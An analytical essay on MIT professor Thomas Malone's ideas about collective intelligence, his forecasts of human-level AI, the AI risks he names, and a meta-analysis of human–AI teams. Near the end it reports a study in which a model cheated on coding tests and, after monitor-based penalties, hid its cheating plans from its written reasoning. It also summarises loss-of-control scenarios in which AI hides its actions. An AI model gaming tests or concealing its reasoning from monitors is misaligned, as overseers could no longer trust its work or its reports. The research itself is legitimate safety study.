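# Thomas Malone on artificial general intelligence, automation and AI risk

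## Malone's work and his idea of collective intelligence

Thomas W. Malone (born 1952) is an American organizational theorist and a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He studies how firms and other groups divide up and coordinate their work. He comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because he has argued publicly that human-level AI is many decades away, that computers are most useful inside groups of people, and that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. Human-level AI here means AI that can do and learn as wide a range of tasks as a person, which most people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Malone came to these views from his study of groups and from a concept he calls collective intelligence.

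Malone studied applied mathematics and computing as an undergraduate, then went to Stanford for a master's degree in engineering-economic systems and a doctorate in cognitive and social psychology. He worked for a time at PARC, Xerox's research laboratory in Palo Alto. At MIT, according to the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Thomas W. Malone*, he founded a Center for Coordination Science and later, in 2006, the Center for Collective Intelligence. In 1987, before the commercial internet, he and his co-authors predicted that electronic communication would lead companies to coordinate more of their business through markets and less through managers' orders. The Economist's *Why collaborative thinking beats individual smarts*, the introduction to a 2018 interview with him, found evidence for that prediction "everywhere", and credited his book *The Future of Work* (2004) with foreseeing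 the splitting of jobs into ever narrower specialties. This is a good record of forecasting what organizations would do with cheap communication, but forecasting what machines will be able to do is quite different. His book *Superminds*, published in May 2018, brings AI into his account of groups.

### The 2012 Edge conversation

In *Collective Intelligence*, a talk for the online science salon Edge, Malone (2012) defines collective intelligence as "groups of individuals acting collectively in ways that seem intelligent". Families, companies, countries and armies all qualify at least some of the time, so collective intelligence is very old, but he thinks the internet has made new kinds possible. For example, Google's search engine draws on links that millions of people have put into their web pages, and thousands of unpaid volunteers write Wikipedia with almost no central control.

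Malone says that collective stupidity is just as possible as collective intelligence, and he wants to know which conditions lead to each. The center's research question is how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer ever has. By 2012 his team had collected over 200 cases and identified about 19 recurring design patterns, which they called "genes". The community behind the Linux operating system has at least two: anyone may contribute code (the "crowd" gene), and Linus Torvalds and a few lieutenants decide which contributions go in (the "hierarchy" gene). The team was also running its own experiment, the Climate CoLab, an online platform where almost 4,000 people were drafting proposals on climate change.

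"Global brain" was the most widely repeated phrase from the conversation. Malone words the idea fairly carefully, saying that as people and computers become more closely connected, it becomes "increasingly useful to think of" all of them together as a kind of global brain. He recommends this as a way of looking at the world, without claiming that the planet has a mind. Near the end of the conversation he goes further and suggests that humanity may be evolving toward a more collectively intelligent society, and that its future as a species may depend on making choices that are wise as well as smart. He repeated this in almost the same words in 2024.

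Malone recalls that in his second year of college, around 1971 or 1972, he read a *Scientific American* article by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT. The article excited him, but he also worried that, at the pace Minsky seemed to describe, researchers might solve all of artificial intelligence before he graduated, leaving nothing for him to do. An older student reassured him that they would not be finished by 1974. Malone observes that many of the problems remained forty years later.

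Malone responds to the difficulty of AI by proposing a different goal. AI researchers had wanted the computer to supply all of the intelligence. Malone asks us to suppose that it is "not cheating" to have people solve part of the problem, and that the combined system is what we wanted all along. A great many intelligent systems could then be built without waiting for the remaining problems of AI to be solved. This appeals to anyone who wants useful systems soon, but it sets aside the question that worries people about AGI, which is what happens once computers can do the whole job without people. Malone gives no date for human-level AI anywhere in the conversation.

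The early reception was friendly. Two days after the conversation appeared, Dvorsky (2012) covered it for the science site io9 in *The emerging science of 'collective intelligence'*. The article calls the conversation "fascinating" and "well worth it", quotes it at length and raises no objection. It also makes the idea a little more dramatic than Malone had, describing a trajectory that might "someday" give rise to the global brain. On December 3 the New York Times's Dot Earth blog also covered the conversation. In the opening, reprinted in Edge's *Exploring Humanity's Evolving 'Global Brain'* (2012), the blogger, who had followed Malone's center for several years, described its subject as humanity's "fast-growing capacity to think outside the box", meaning outside an individual's skull.

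### An IQ test for groups

Dvorsky did not discuss the empirical part of the conversation, in which Malone described trying to build an intelligence test for groups with Anita Woolley of Carnegie Mellon University, Christopher Chabris of Union College and two others. The idea comes from intelligence tests for individuals. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others, and psychologists summarize that overlap in a single statistical factor called general intelligence. Malone describes bringing about 200 groups of two to five people into the laboratory and giving each group five or ten tasks, such as thinking up uses for a brick, answering IQ-test questions, planning a shopping trip under constraints, or building with Lego under a complicated set of rules. One factor, in effect a weighted average of a group's scores, predicted how well the group would do across the whole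 range of tasks. Groups scored higher when their members were socially perceptive, which the researchers measured by asking people to guess emotions from photographs of eyes, and when nobody dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, and women's higher average scores on the eyes test largely explained this result.

The published figures support Malone, though they are less dramatic than his account. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports on 699 people in 192 groups, with 40 groups of three in the first study and 152 groups of two to five in the second. The factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 percent in the second, about the same as in tests of individuals. In the first study it also predicted how well a group would later play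 checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). The correlations behind the popular version of the result are much smaller. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated with the factor at 0.15, and their average social perceptiveness at 0.26. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that each accounts for, roughly 2 percent and 7 percent. Uneven turn-taking had the strongest link, at −0.41, but only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded who was speaking. The data support Malone's remark that putting a bunch of smart people together isn't enough, but they are weak evidence for how to assemble an intelligent group.

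Later work has left the factor in dispute. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce it had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. In the same year, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Malone and Woolley, reported strong support for the factor across 22 studies in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, but all 22 were the team's own, an objection Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) raise in *High-performing teams*. I think Malone's views on AI can hold without the single factor, as long as the way people work together matters beyond their individual talent. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, still found that social perceptiveness helped, although individual intelligence mattered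 far more in their pairs (a correlation of 0.65) than it had in 2010.

### Superminds, hyperconnectivity and two kinds of intelligence

In his 2018 book, Malone used the name "supermind" for a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent. He told Guszcza and Schwartz (2019), two Deloitte consultants who published their interview with him as *Superminds*, that collective intelligence is best thought of as the property that a supermind has. A supermind may contain both people and computers (a human–computer group, for short), or it may consist only of computers, or of bees or bacteria. In *Superminds*, Malone credits such groups of people with almost everything humans have achieved.

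A term that covers a bee colony, a neighborhood and the global economy rules out very little. It starts to do some work when Malone sorts superminds by the way they make decisions. He has five forms, and in March 2024 he went through them with examples for Asian Management Insights' *Shaping a collaborative future*:

- In a hierarchy, the group delegates its decisions to particular members. At Google, algorithms make all the operational decisions behind a page of search results, and people manage, train and maintain the algorithms.
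- In a democracy, members vote. Under "liquid democracy" voters can decide the issues they care about themselves and hand their vote on everything else to another person, or to a computer.
- In a market, the group's decision is just the sum of many agreements between buyers and sellers. Programs have long traded alongside people in financial markets.
- In a community, members reach an informal consensus based on shared norms, as the people and bots who edit Wikipedia do.
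- In an ecosystem, whoever has the most power gets their way. Malone's example is countries competing with one another in trade, culture and war.

Most real situations involve several of these at once. A government hierarchy enforces laws, but voters choose the government, and their values come from their communities. The combination works less well in social media feeds, where people come for a community but the company earns its money from advertising and often tunes the filtering algorithm for that market. Malone uses the scheme mainly to generate design ideas. For instance, a society could leave fake news to markets (which, he told Guszcza and Schwartz, had not worked very well), have government regulate it, or let respected organizations rate the credibility of news sources. The scheme helps people avoid overlooking an option, but they need other evidence to choose between them.

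Malone says computers can make a supermind smarter in two ways. They can contribute their own intelligence, or they can provide what he calls hyperconnectivity, which means linking people to other people, and often to computers, at a scale and in ways that were not possible before. In 2019 he thought hyperconnectivity mattered more, pointing out that most people used computers for email, the web, word processing and social media, none of which involved much AI. He suspected that we overestimate AI because intelligent machines are much easier to imagine than to build, and that we underestimate hyperconnectivity because we have already linked billions of people but can't picture what they might do together.

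That was a fair description of how people used computers in early 2019, and he added that he did not expect it to change anytime soon. ChatGPT fits the description awkwardly. In the 2024 interview, Malone counts it as a case of computers making superminds smarter, because it would have been impossible without the vast amount of text that people had put on the internet. He is right that it depended on that text, but someone who asks ChatGPT a question is conversing with a machine and is connected to those people only through what they once wrote.

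Malone also relies on a distinction between specialized and general intelligence. In slides for a talk also called *Superminds*, Malone (2018) defines specialized intelligence as "the ability to achieve specific goals in a given environment" and general intelligence as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in different environments". His favorite illustration is Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not have played tic-tac-toe. Similarly, a self-driving car that copes well with traffic can't take a box off a warehouse shelf. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that even the most advanced programs of the day had only specialized intelligence, and that a five-year-old had more general intelligence than any of them. The child could hold a more sensible conversation about a much wider range of topics and get around better in an unpredictable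 physical environment.

By 2024 the first half of that comparison no longer held. Malone said that ChatGPT can "conduct intelligent conversations about an amazing range of topics", which is very nearly the ability he had credited to the child but not to computers. He did not return to the second half, about the physical world. He also didn't say whether a program like this still counts as specialized, and his definitions don't settle it, because "a wide range of goals" is a matter of degree. They place Watson near the specialized end of a scale and a person far toward the general end, but don't specify where on it a machine becomes general.

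## When human-level AI will arrive, and the dangers Malone sees

In 2018 and again in 2020, Malone predicted that human-level AI was many decades away, though his definitions don't determine when a machine would count as generally intelligent.

### The forecasts and their dates

The first came in May 2018, the month *Superminds* was published, when Malone spoke to Kara Baskin for *In 'Superminds,' an argument for calm about robots, artificial intelligence, and jobs* (2018). His two reasons were the comparison with a five-year-old and his point that intelligent machines are easier to imagine than to build, especially since science fiction is full of them. He added that the media had made human-level AI seem closer than it was. The first reason shows how wide the gap was in 2018 but not how fast it was closing. The second explains why people might be too optimistic, but it doesn't help determine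 whether the right answer is thirty years or a hundred. In an excerpt from the book, Malone gives no date and writes of general AI "whenever it happens".

He repeated the forecast in December 2020 with two MIT colleagues: Daniela Rus, a roboticist who directs the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), and Robert Laubacher of Malone's center. Rus's co-authorship gives the forecast the backing of an AI researcher as well as a management professor. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Malone, Rus and Laubacher, 2020) describes GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI had released that summer, as a step toward AGI, but says it didn't really "understand" anything it generated. The summary puts "complete, human-level artificial intelligence" at least many decades away. The body of the brief is a little less definite, saying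 "probably still many decades", and adds that human-level AI will very likely come someday, barring a major societal disaster.

In an episode of the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast that appeared after ChatGPT's release and no later than September 2024, Malone compared generative AI with the internet in 1999. He said we were probably in a hype cycle, exaggerating the benefits of something very good and especially how soon they would come. Almost everything people expected "next year" in 1999 did happen, he said, but it took another ten or even twenty years to become a big deal. He expected some disillusionment with generative AI too, but warned that organizations that ignored it might be left behind.

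All the reasons Malone gives for delay are about organizations. People need time to learn new skills, companies need time to change how they work, and not everybody wants to go first. These are good reasons to expect slow adoption, and Malone has experience with this kind of prediction, since his successful 1987 forecast was also about what organizations would do with a new technology. But a company can spend ten years reorganizing around a machine that already exists, so the 1999 comparison could be right whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or in 2080. Malone didn't use it to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

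In October 2024 he told MIT Sloan's *AI Expert Spotlight* that we could usefully view current AI systems as a new "species" of intelligence, better than humans at some things and worse at others. He had probably been thinking along these lines for a while, since the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence lists a September 2023 article from the newsletter Mind and Iron, based on an interview with him and titled "AI means sharing our planet with a new form of intelligence". In the 2024 interview he does not compare AI with a five-year-old or give a date for human-level AI, and his statements of December 2025 and May 2026 are about copyright. His last known forecast of human-level AI is therefore six years old, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his present view.

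### Twenty years away for sixty years

The 2020 forecast relies heavily on one historical argument. Malone and his co-authors cite a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of predictions made since the field began. On average, they write, experts and nonexperts alike have expected human-level AI in about 20 years, so it "has seemed 20 years away for the last 60 years". They grant that the prediction could be right this time, but think it very unlikely. Malone had already used the same data in his 2018 slides, which reproduce a chart from Armstrong and Sotala's paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The chart plots each predicted date against the year of the forecast, and Malone added a trend line.

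Armstrong and Sotala did find something like this. In the 95 dated predictions they studied, experts and nonexperts alike most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. But their main conclusion was that such predictions are poor. Experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of nonexperts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. A trend line through the points shows the tendency to say "twenty years" more clearly than the scatter, which is what Armstrong and Sotala thought mattered.

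If experts are bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, the natural conclusion is that we should be very unsure of the date. Malone and his colleagues conclude instead that it will arrive late. But "many decades" is also an expert prediction, and nothing in Armstrong and Sotala's data suggests that experts who predict distant dates are more accurate than those who predict near ones.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much sixty years of failure should count. It is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened when you know only how long people have been waiting. After N years without success, the chance of success within the next n years is n/(N + n + 1). With N = 60 and n = 20, this gives 20/81, or about 25 percent, which isn't "very unlikely". The chance reaches 50 percent after 61 more years, which gives some support to "many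 decades" as a middle estimate. But the rule leaves out everything known about computers, so it can only be a starting point.

The argument has two other problems. A forecast made in 2005 that AI was twenty years away had not yet failed in 2020, so the sixty years of predictions contained only about forty years of failures. Malone had lived through one of the early failures, as a student worried that AI would be finished before he graduated. The argument would also sound just as convincing in the last year before human-level AI arrived, because the record of failed predictions would be even longer by then. It is a good reply to someone who says "experts expect it in twenty years, so it will be here in twenty years", but a weak one to someone who points to what machines can now do.

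### The limits of 2020 and the machines since then

Malone and colleagues wrote in the brief that AI in 2020 was nowhere close to matching the breadth and depth of human perception, reasoning, communication and creativity. It usually couldn't act creatively or put together unfamiliar combinations of ideas. Deep learning, the method behind most advances at the time, mainly recognized patterns and could not infer "symbols, abstractions, and functional connections" as people easily do. A program could translate English into French without understanding what was being said. Such systems also needed huge amounts of data and computing power, couldn't explain their decisions, and could fail after a tiny change to the input.

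The part about reasoning and abstraction has held up poorly. By July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* that the model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, within the same two four-and-a-half-hour sessions that human contestants get. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its own models.

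Most Olympiad problems require a complete proof, and the organizers choose new ones each year, so a contestant can't simply recall the answers. It is hard to see how a system could write such proofs without working with symbols and abstractions, whether or not we decide it "understands" them.

The result also bears on Malone's distinction between specialized and general intelligence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind (2024) had reported a silver-medal score in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, but with two systems built specially for mathematics. People had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 model, the same kind of model that holds a conversation, read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it did better than the specialized systems.

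These results remove one of the main reasons for the 2020 forecast, so anyone who still expects human-level AI to take many decades needs a different argument, such as the difficulty of physical tasks or the unreliability of the systems. An Olympiad proof doesn't show that a machine can repair the plumbing under a kitchen sink, which was the brief's example of an unpredictable physical skill, or that the systems are no longer brittle or opaque.

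To their credit, Malone, Rus and Laubacher never claimed that the things on their list were impossible for computers in principle. They reject claims such as "computers will never be really creative", and they say that nobody knows the exact limits of machine learning, of the older logic-based methods, or of the two combined. I find this hard to reconcile with their confidence about dates, because without knowing how far the existing methods would go, they were not in a position to call human-level AI within twenty years very unlikely.

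AI researchers disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, and their estimates have changed. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. But when respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

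The survey doesn't refute Malone and his colleagues, since it leaves an even chance that human-level AI won't arrive by 2047. It doesn't support their confidence either, because the pooled answers gave a one in ten chance that it would arrive by 2027, only seven years after the brief. The 69-year gap between the answers to two questions that mean nearly the same thing also illustrates Armstrong and Sotala's point about how unreliable such dates are. The researchers answered before either of the Olympiad results.

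### The dangers Malone names

Malone is optimistic about computers in the long run, but he told Asian Management Insights in 2024 that he doesn't think they are guaranteed to make things better, and he named fake news, addictive social media and killer robots as dangers. Fake news that sways voters is his example of computers making a supermind more stupid. Killer robots belong to what he calls ecosystems, where the powerful get their way, because new weapons can change who is powerful.

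Malone traces addictive feeds to how companies make money. On the podcast he admitted to checking the newspapers on his phone several times a day when he shouldn't. In principle we could all just stop, he said, but very wealthy companies have strong incentives to capture our attention whether or not it's good for us. Their real customers are the advertisers, and if users paid through subscriptions, the companies would have much more reason to give them what they want. As he often does, Malone mainly blames how the group is organized (here, a market in which the users aren't the customers) rather than the technology.

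In October 2024, Malone told MIT Sloan that he was less concerned about AI perpetuating past harms, such as biased hiring, than about new and much bigger ones, such as robots that kill people and large-scale deception with simulated videos of real people. He also said that AI is in one sense no different from many earlier technologies. People can misuse it deliberately, as they can knives and nuclear power, or it can do harm that nobody intended, as cars and unsafe bridges do. This comparison seems at odds with his remark in the same interview that AI is like a new species, because people would have to learn to live with a new species and might not know what it would do once it became more capable than they are.

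Pasquale, Malone and Ting warn in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025) that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once AI can produce cheap substitutes. Malone first proposed a remedy in 2023, a "learnright" that would give copyright holders the exclusive right to license their work for training AI. He told MIT Sloan in May 2026 that without something like it, people will probably have much less incentive to create new content.

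The 2020 brief adds a more technical danger. In older software, an engineer can trace a decision through the code, but a deep learning system doesn't show how it reached its output. Its users therefore can't easily notice when it starts to behave abnormally, and a rare or unexpected input could lead to a failure "with catastrophic consequences". As an example of this brittleness, the brief describes an image recognition system that identified a dog as an ostrich after researchers slightly changed the photograph. Criminals could use the same technique to control what a system predicts. Malone and his co-authors describe several lines of work on the problem, including programs that probe a model from outside and models that are inherently easier to interpret. Of all the dangers Malone discusses, this one is closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, because it can arise without anyone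 misusing the system or making money from the harm.

### Whether people will stay in charge

Many of those researchers worry most that people might lose control of AI. The brief raises this on its first page of text, asking whether superintelligent computers will someday take over the world, "finding little use for the humans who created them". It also asks about mass unemployment in that paragraph, and goes on to answer that question at length. Its summary addresses takeover only with the forecast that human-level AI is many decades away, so for the foreseeable future the most promising uses of AI will involve people and computers working together. None of the summary's recommendations deals with keeping control of very capable systems.

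The question would be less urgent if human-level AI were far off, but it would still need an answer. Miles Brundage (2015) had already argued in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, that safety research was worth doing now even if advanced AI was decades away. If human-level AI is no longer far off, the brief offers no other argument for its position.

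Malone came closer to an answer in 2024. He told Asian Management Insights that however much computers can do, "we will probably still want humans" to set goals for them and to judge the results by human values. He said people will often manage computers as well as other people. This is a sensible account of what we will want, but it doesn't address the worry about losing control, which is that we might want to stay in charge and fail to.

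His own work gives some reasons for doubt. On the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast he explained that managers find it harder than they expect to change a company, because the people below them have their own incentives and ideas and don't follow orders perfectly. He also said his team had found it surprisingly hard to judge the quality of an advertisement, a short story or a picture. He made the first point about human employees and the second about measuring performance, but if those tasks are hard, it isn't obvious why it should be easy to manage and judge machines that know more than their managers do.

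The International AI Safety Report (January 2025), which nearly a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways people might lose control of AI. In the active version, AI systems undermine oversight, for example by hiding what they are doing. In the passive version, people hand more and more decisions to AI and stop supervising them meaningfully, perhaps because the decisions have become too complicated or because competitors are doing the same. The passive version is more awkward for Malone, because people could go on setting goals and approving results on paper long after they had stopped understanding either. The experts agreed that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control, but disagreed widely about how likely it was within the next several years. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio had already described profound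 differences among AI scientists on this question.

Competition also worries people at MIT, where Malone works. When MIT researchers asked 272 experts which AI risks could do the most harm within five years, MIT Sloan picked out competitive pressure and dangerous AI capabilities as the threats for businesses. Malone's scheme covers competitive pressure, since companies racing one another form what he calls an ecosystem, but he doesn't connect it with human control in the dangers he lists. His colleague Michiel Bakker, who used to build frontier AI models in industry, questions whether collective intelligence will remain a human advantage. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Bakker said it has helped people get very far, but "there is no fundamental reason why machines can't do the same". He wasn't replying to Malone, whose definition of a supermind has always allowed for groups made up only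 of computers.

An experiment at OpenAI bears more directly on the idea that people will judge the results. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making tests pass without writing the code they were meant to check. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting and often stated its plan to cheat, so a second, weaker model could catch much of the cheating by reading that reasoning. The researchers then penalized the first model during training whenever the second found such a plan. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated at a significant rate, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

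A human manager who reads a model's plan, spots a cheat and penalizes it is doing just what Malone has in mind. In this experiment, that kind of correction eventually made the model's cheating on programming tests harder to see. The experiment doesn't show that such a model would take over the world.

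## Whether people and computers together do better than either alone

Malone doesn't think we have to wait for human-level AI to get far more out of computers. In an excerpt from *Superminds*, he starts with the human brain, a group of billions of neurons that together act in ways that seem intelligent. If our own general intelligence is collective, one of the best ways to build an artificial version may be to combine many kinds of AI in a single system. Marvin Minsky had suggested something similar in his writing on the "society of mind", in which many small "agents", none of them very intelligent, add up to an intelligent whole.

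Malone's example is Watson, IBM's quiz program, which ran thousands of such agents. For one *Jeopardy!* clue, Watson had to name the president under whom the United States gave full recognition to Communist China. Some agents proposed presidents' names. Others searched encyclopedias for material on "recognition" and "Communist China", combined it with common-sense knowledge and proposed more names, probably including those of the officials involved. Many agents then weighed different kinds of evidence and in effect voted. The answer with the highest confidence, Jimmy Carter, was correct.

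Malone thinks real general AI will very likely combine specialized forms of reasoning in this way. The evidence so far does not favor that prediction. At the Mathematical Olympiad, a general model did better than the previous year's specialized systems. One could still look for a society of agents inside a single neural network, but then it is hard to see what would count against the prediction.

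Malone's more important claim is that, long before general AI exists, we can build societies of mind that include people. People supply the general intelligence and other skills that the machines lack, and machines supply knowledge and specialized abilities that the people lack. This develops his 2012 remark about "not cheating" into a design. In *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review the same month as the book, he predicted superminds "smarter than any groups or individuals our planet has ever known".

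The argument also needs a way for the group to tell which member to believe on each question, which the excerpt doesn't supply. Without one, a group whose members are good at different things won't do well. Watson's confidence scores served this purpose. When one person works with one AI, the person usually decides, so they have to be able to tell when the AI is wrong. The argument also gets weaker over time, as computers gain the general intelligence that people now supply.

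### Computers in the group

Malone contrasts his approach with the common advice to keep "humans in the loop". He told Guszcza and Schwartz that the phrase usually means computers will do almost everything and some people will stay around in case something goes wrong. He would rather start with the groups of people who already do most things and ask where a computer could help, which he calls putting "computers in the group". This means considering everything a group does, including how its members communicate, rather than looking for gaps in what a machine can do.

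The older phrase, "human-in-the-loop," is also vague. In a field experiment, 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a complex business problem. The researchers analyzed nearly 5,000 exchanges and wrote in Fortune (2026) that the phrase covered three radically different ways of working, with different effects on performance and on people's skills.

Malone gives computers four possible roles in a group, based on the roles people play for one another. A spreadsheet is a tool, because it does exactly what you tell it and little without your attention. An assistant takes more initiative and may have information you don't. Guszcza gave the example of insurance programs that complete the simplest cases and leave people more time for those that need judgment. Malone agreed and added autocorrect as a less reliable example. To illustrate the role of peer, he described a project with Yiftach Nagar in which programs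 learned to predict the next play in American football games and then joined prediction markets alongside people.

The last role is manager. He said this can alarm people, but stoplights replaced police officers at busy intersections and people now consider that normal. He also counts Foldit, a system for finding new ways to fold protein molecules, because the computer evaluates people's work, as a manager does. People think up the shapes, and the computer calculates their potential energy. Foldit is probably his best example, because each side does only the part it is better at, and nobody has to decide case by case whether to trust the person or the computer.

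### How readers took the book

Reviewers liked *Superminds* but did not test its main claim. Kirkus Reviews called it "rich in speculation", gave climate change as an example of a problem that groups of people and computers might tackle, and recommended it to fans of Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker. The Economist ran an interview and an extract rather than a review. In The Wall Street Journal, Irving Wladawsky-Berger, then a visiting lecturer at MIT, restated Malone's argument that people and machines each supply what the other lacks, according to MIT News.

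The book's page at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence reprints praise from Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales, the novelist Vernor Vinge and others. These endorsements are promotional, so they are little evidence that the book is right. In one of them, Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, praises Malone for explaining "why AI works best when combined with humans", a claim Malone's own team later found to be untrue on average.

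The Deloitte consultants Guszcza and Schwartz (2020) also adopt Malone's word "superminds" in *Superminds, not substitutes*, but they use it only for systems that combine people and machines. They contrast it with the "substitution" view, in which machines take over more and more tasks and people keep whatever is left. Their best-known example is a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, where two amateurs with three ordinary laptops beat grandmasters with much more powerful computers. Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. They also cite a study in which 13 radiologists and two AI programs, linked by a tool modeled on honeybee swarms, made better diagnoses than either the radiologists or the programs did alone.

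The radiology study is the kind of evidence needed to test Malone's claim, because it measured people alone, machines alone and the two together. But it is one study, and the chess result is one tournament from a time when chess programs were much weaker. Enthusiasts can always find a few cases like these, so learning what usually happens required collecting the failures as well.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

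By the end of 2023, Malone had seen enough failures to change his emphasis. In a CSAIL Alliances podcast episode listed under December 4, 2023, he said his team had expected it to be easy to combine people and computers in ways that led to huge improvements, but it had turned out "a lot harder than I thought". Their own experiments found some improvements, but in other people's studies the combination often did worse. He said it must be wrong to call combining them a bad idea, because some combinations are amazingly powerful. He had already given Google Search and ChatGPT as examples, but neither shows whether a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone.

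In October 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review of other people's studies. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 1, 2020 and June 30, 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. The 74 papers described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes.

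They looked for two effects in these data. Human augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Human–AI synergy means that the pair does better than either alone, so the researchers compared each pair with whichever of the two had scored higher. They measured both effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples.

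| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

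AI helped people a lot, but on average, using whichever was stronger, the person or the AI, alone would have worked better still. This comparison is demanding because an organization has to find out which is stronger before it can choose. It is also the right one for Malone's claim, because a group that is smarter than any person or computer has to do better than both.

On creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, combinations of people and AI did better on average than the best of either alone, but that average came from only 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. According to MIT's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the combinations were "often better" on many creative tasks. The data do establish that creation tasks went better than decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. About 85 percent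 of the effect sizes came from decision tasks.

The biggest difference depended on who was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks from one earlier study by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy in both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
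| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people must have been poor at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, and the pair was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong, then exactly one of them was right in about 48 percent of cases. To reach 69 percent accuracy overall, the pair must have chosen the right answer in about 60 percent of those cases. Always following the AI would have been right in 69 percent of them, so people's own judgment made the results worse. With the birds, under the same assumptions, exactly one was right in about 36 percent of cases. The pair must have chosen correctly in about 86 percent of those, compared with 61 percent if people had always trusted themselves. These figures are rough, because the mistakes were surely somewhat related, but they fit the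 researchers' hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The same arithmetic suggests that synergy gets harder as AI improves. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the person 70 percent, then when exactly one of them is right, it is the AI 89 percent of the time. A person who overrules the AI has to be extremely good at spotting its rare mistakes just to do as well as the AI would alone.

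Malone called the negative average "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, but said it was not a reason to give up on collaboration. He and his co-authors think the problem was how the experiments combined people and AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. This is a fairly crude version of the assistant, one of Malone's four roles. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, as Foldit does. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but it was based on only four effect sizes, and the interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the combination helped or hurt.

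A better reason to think the result doesn't settle Malone's larger claim is that the researchers could include only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. Malone has always hoped that people and computers together will do things that neither could do before, and the analysis excludes such things by design. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

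### Replies and newer studies

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), a group led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, gave the most direct reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which re-examines the same 74 papers. They argue that the poor average result comes partly from experiments that gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right, so participants could hardly find out when the AI was reliable.

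Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and those tended to show more synergy (0.12, against −0.17 without it), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with an average of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This would help make sense of the puzzling 2024 finding that explanations seemed to make no difference overall. An explanation may simply make people trust the AI more, unless they can check whether that trust is justified.

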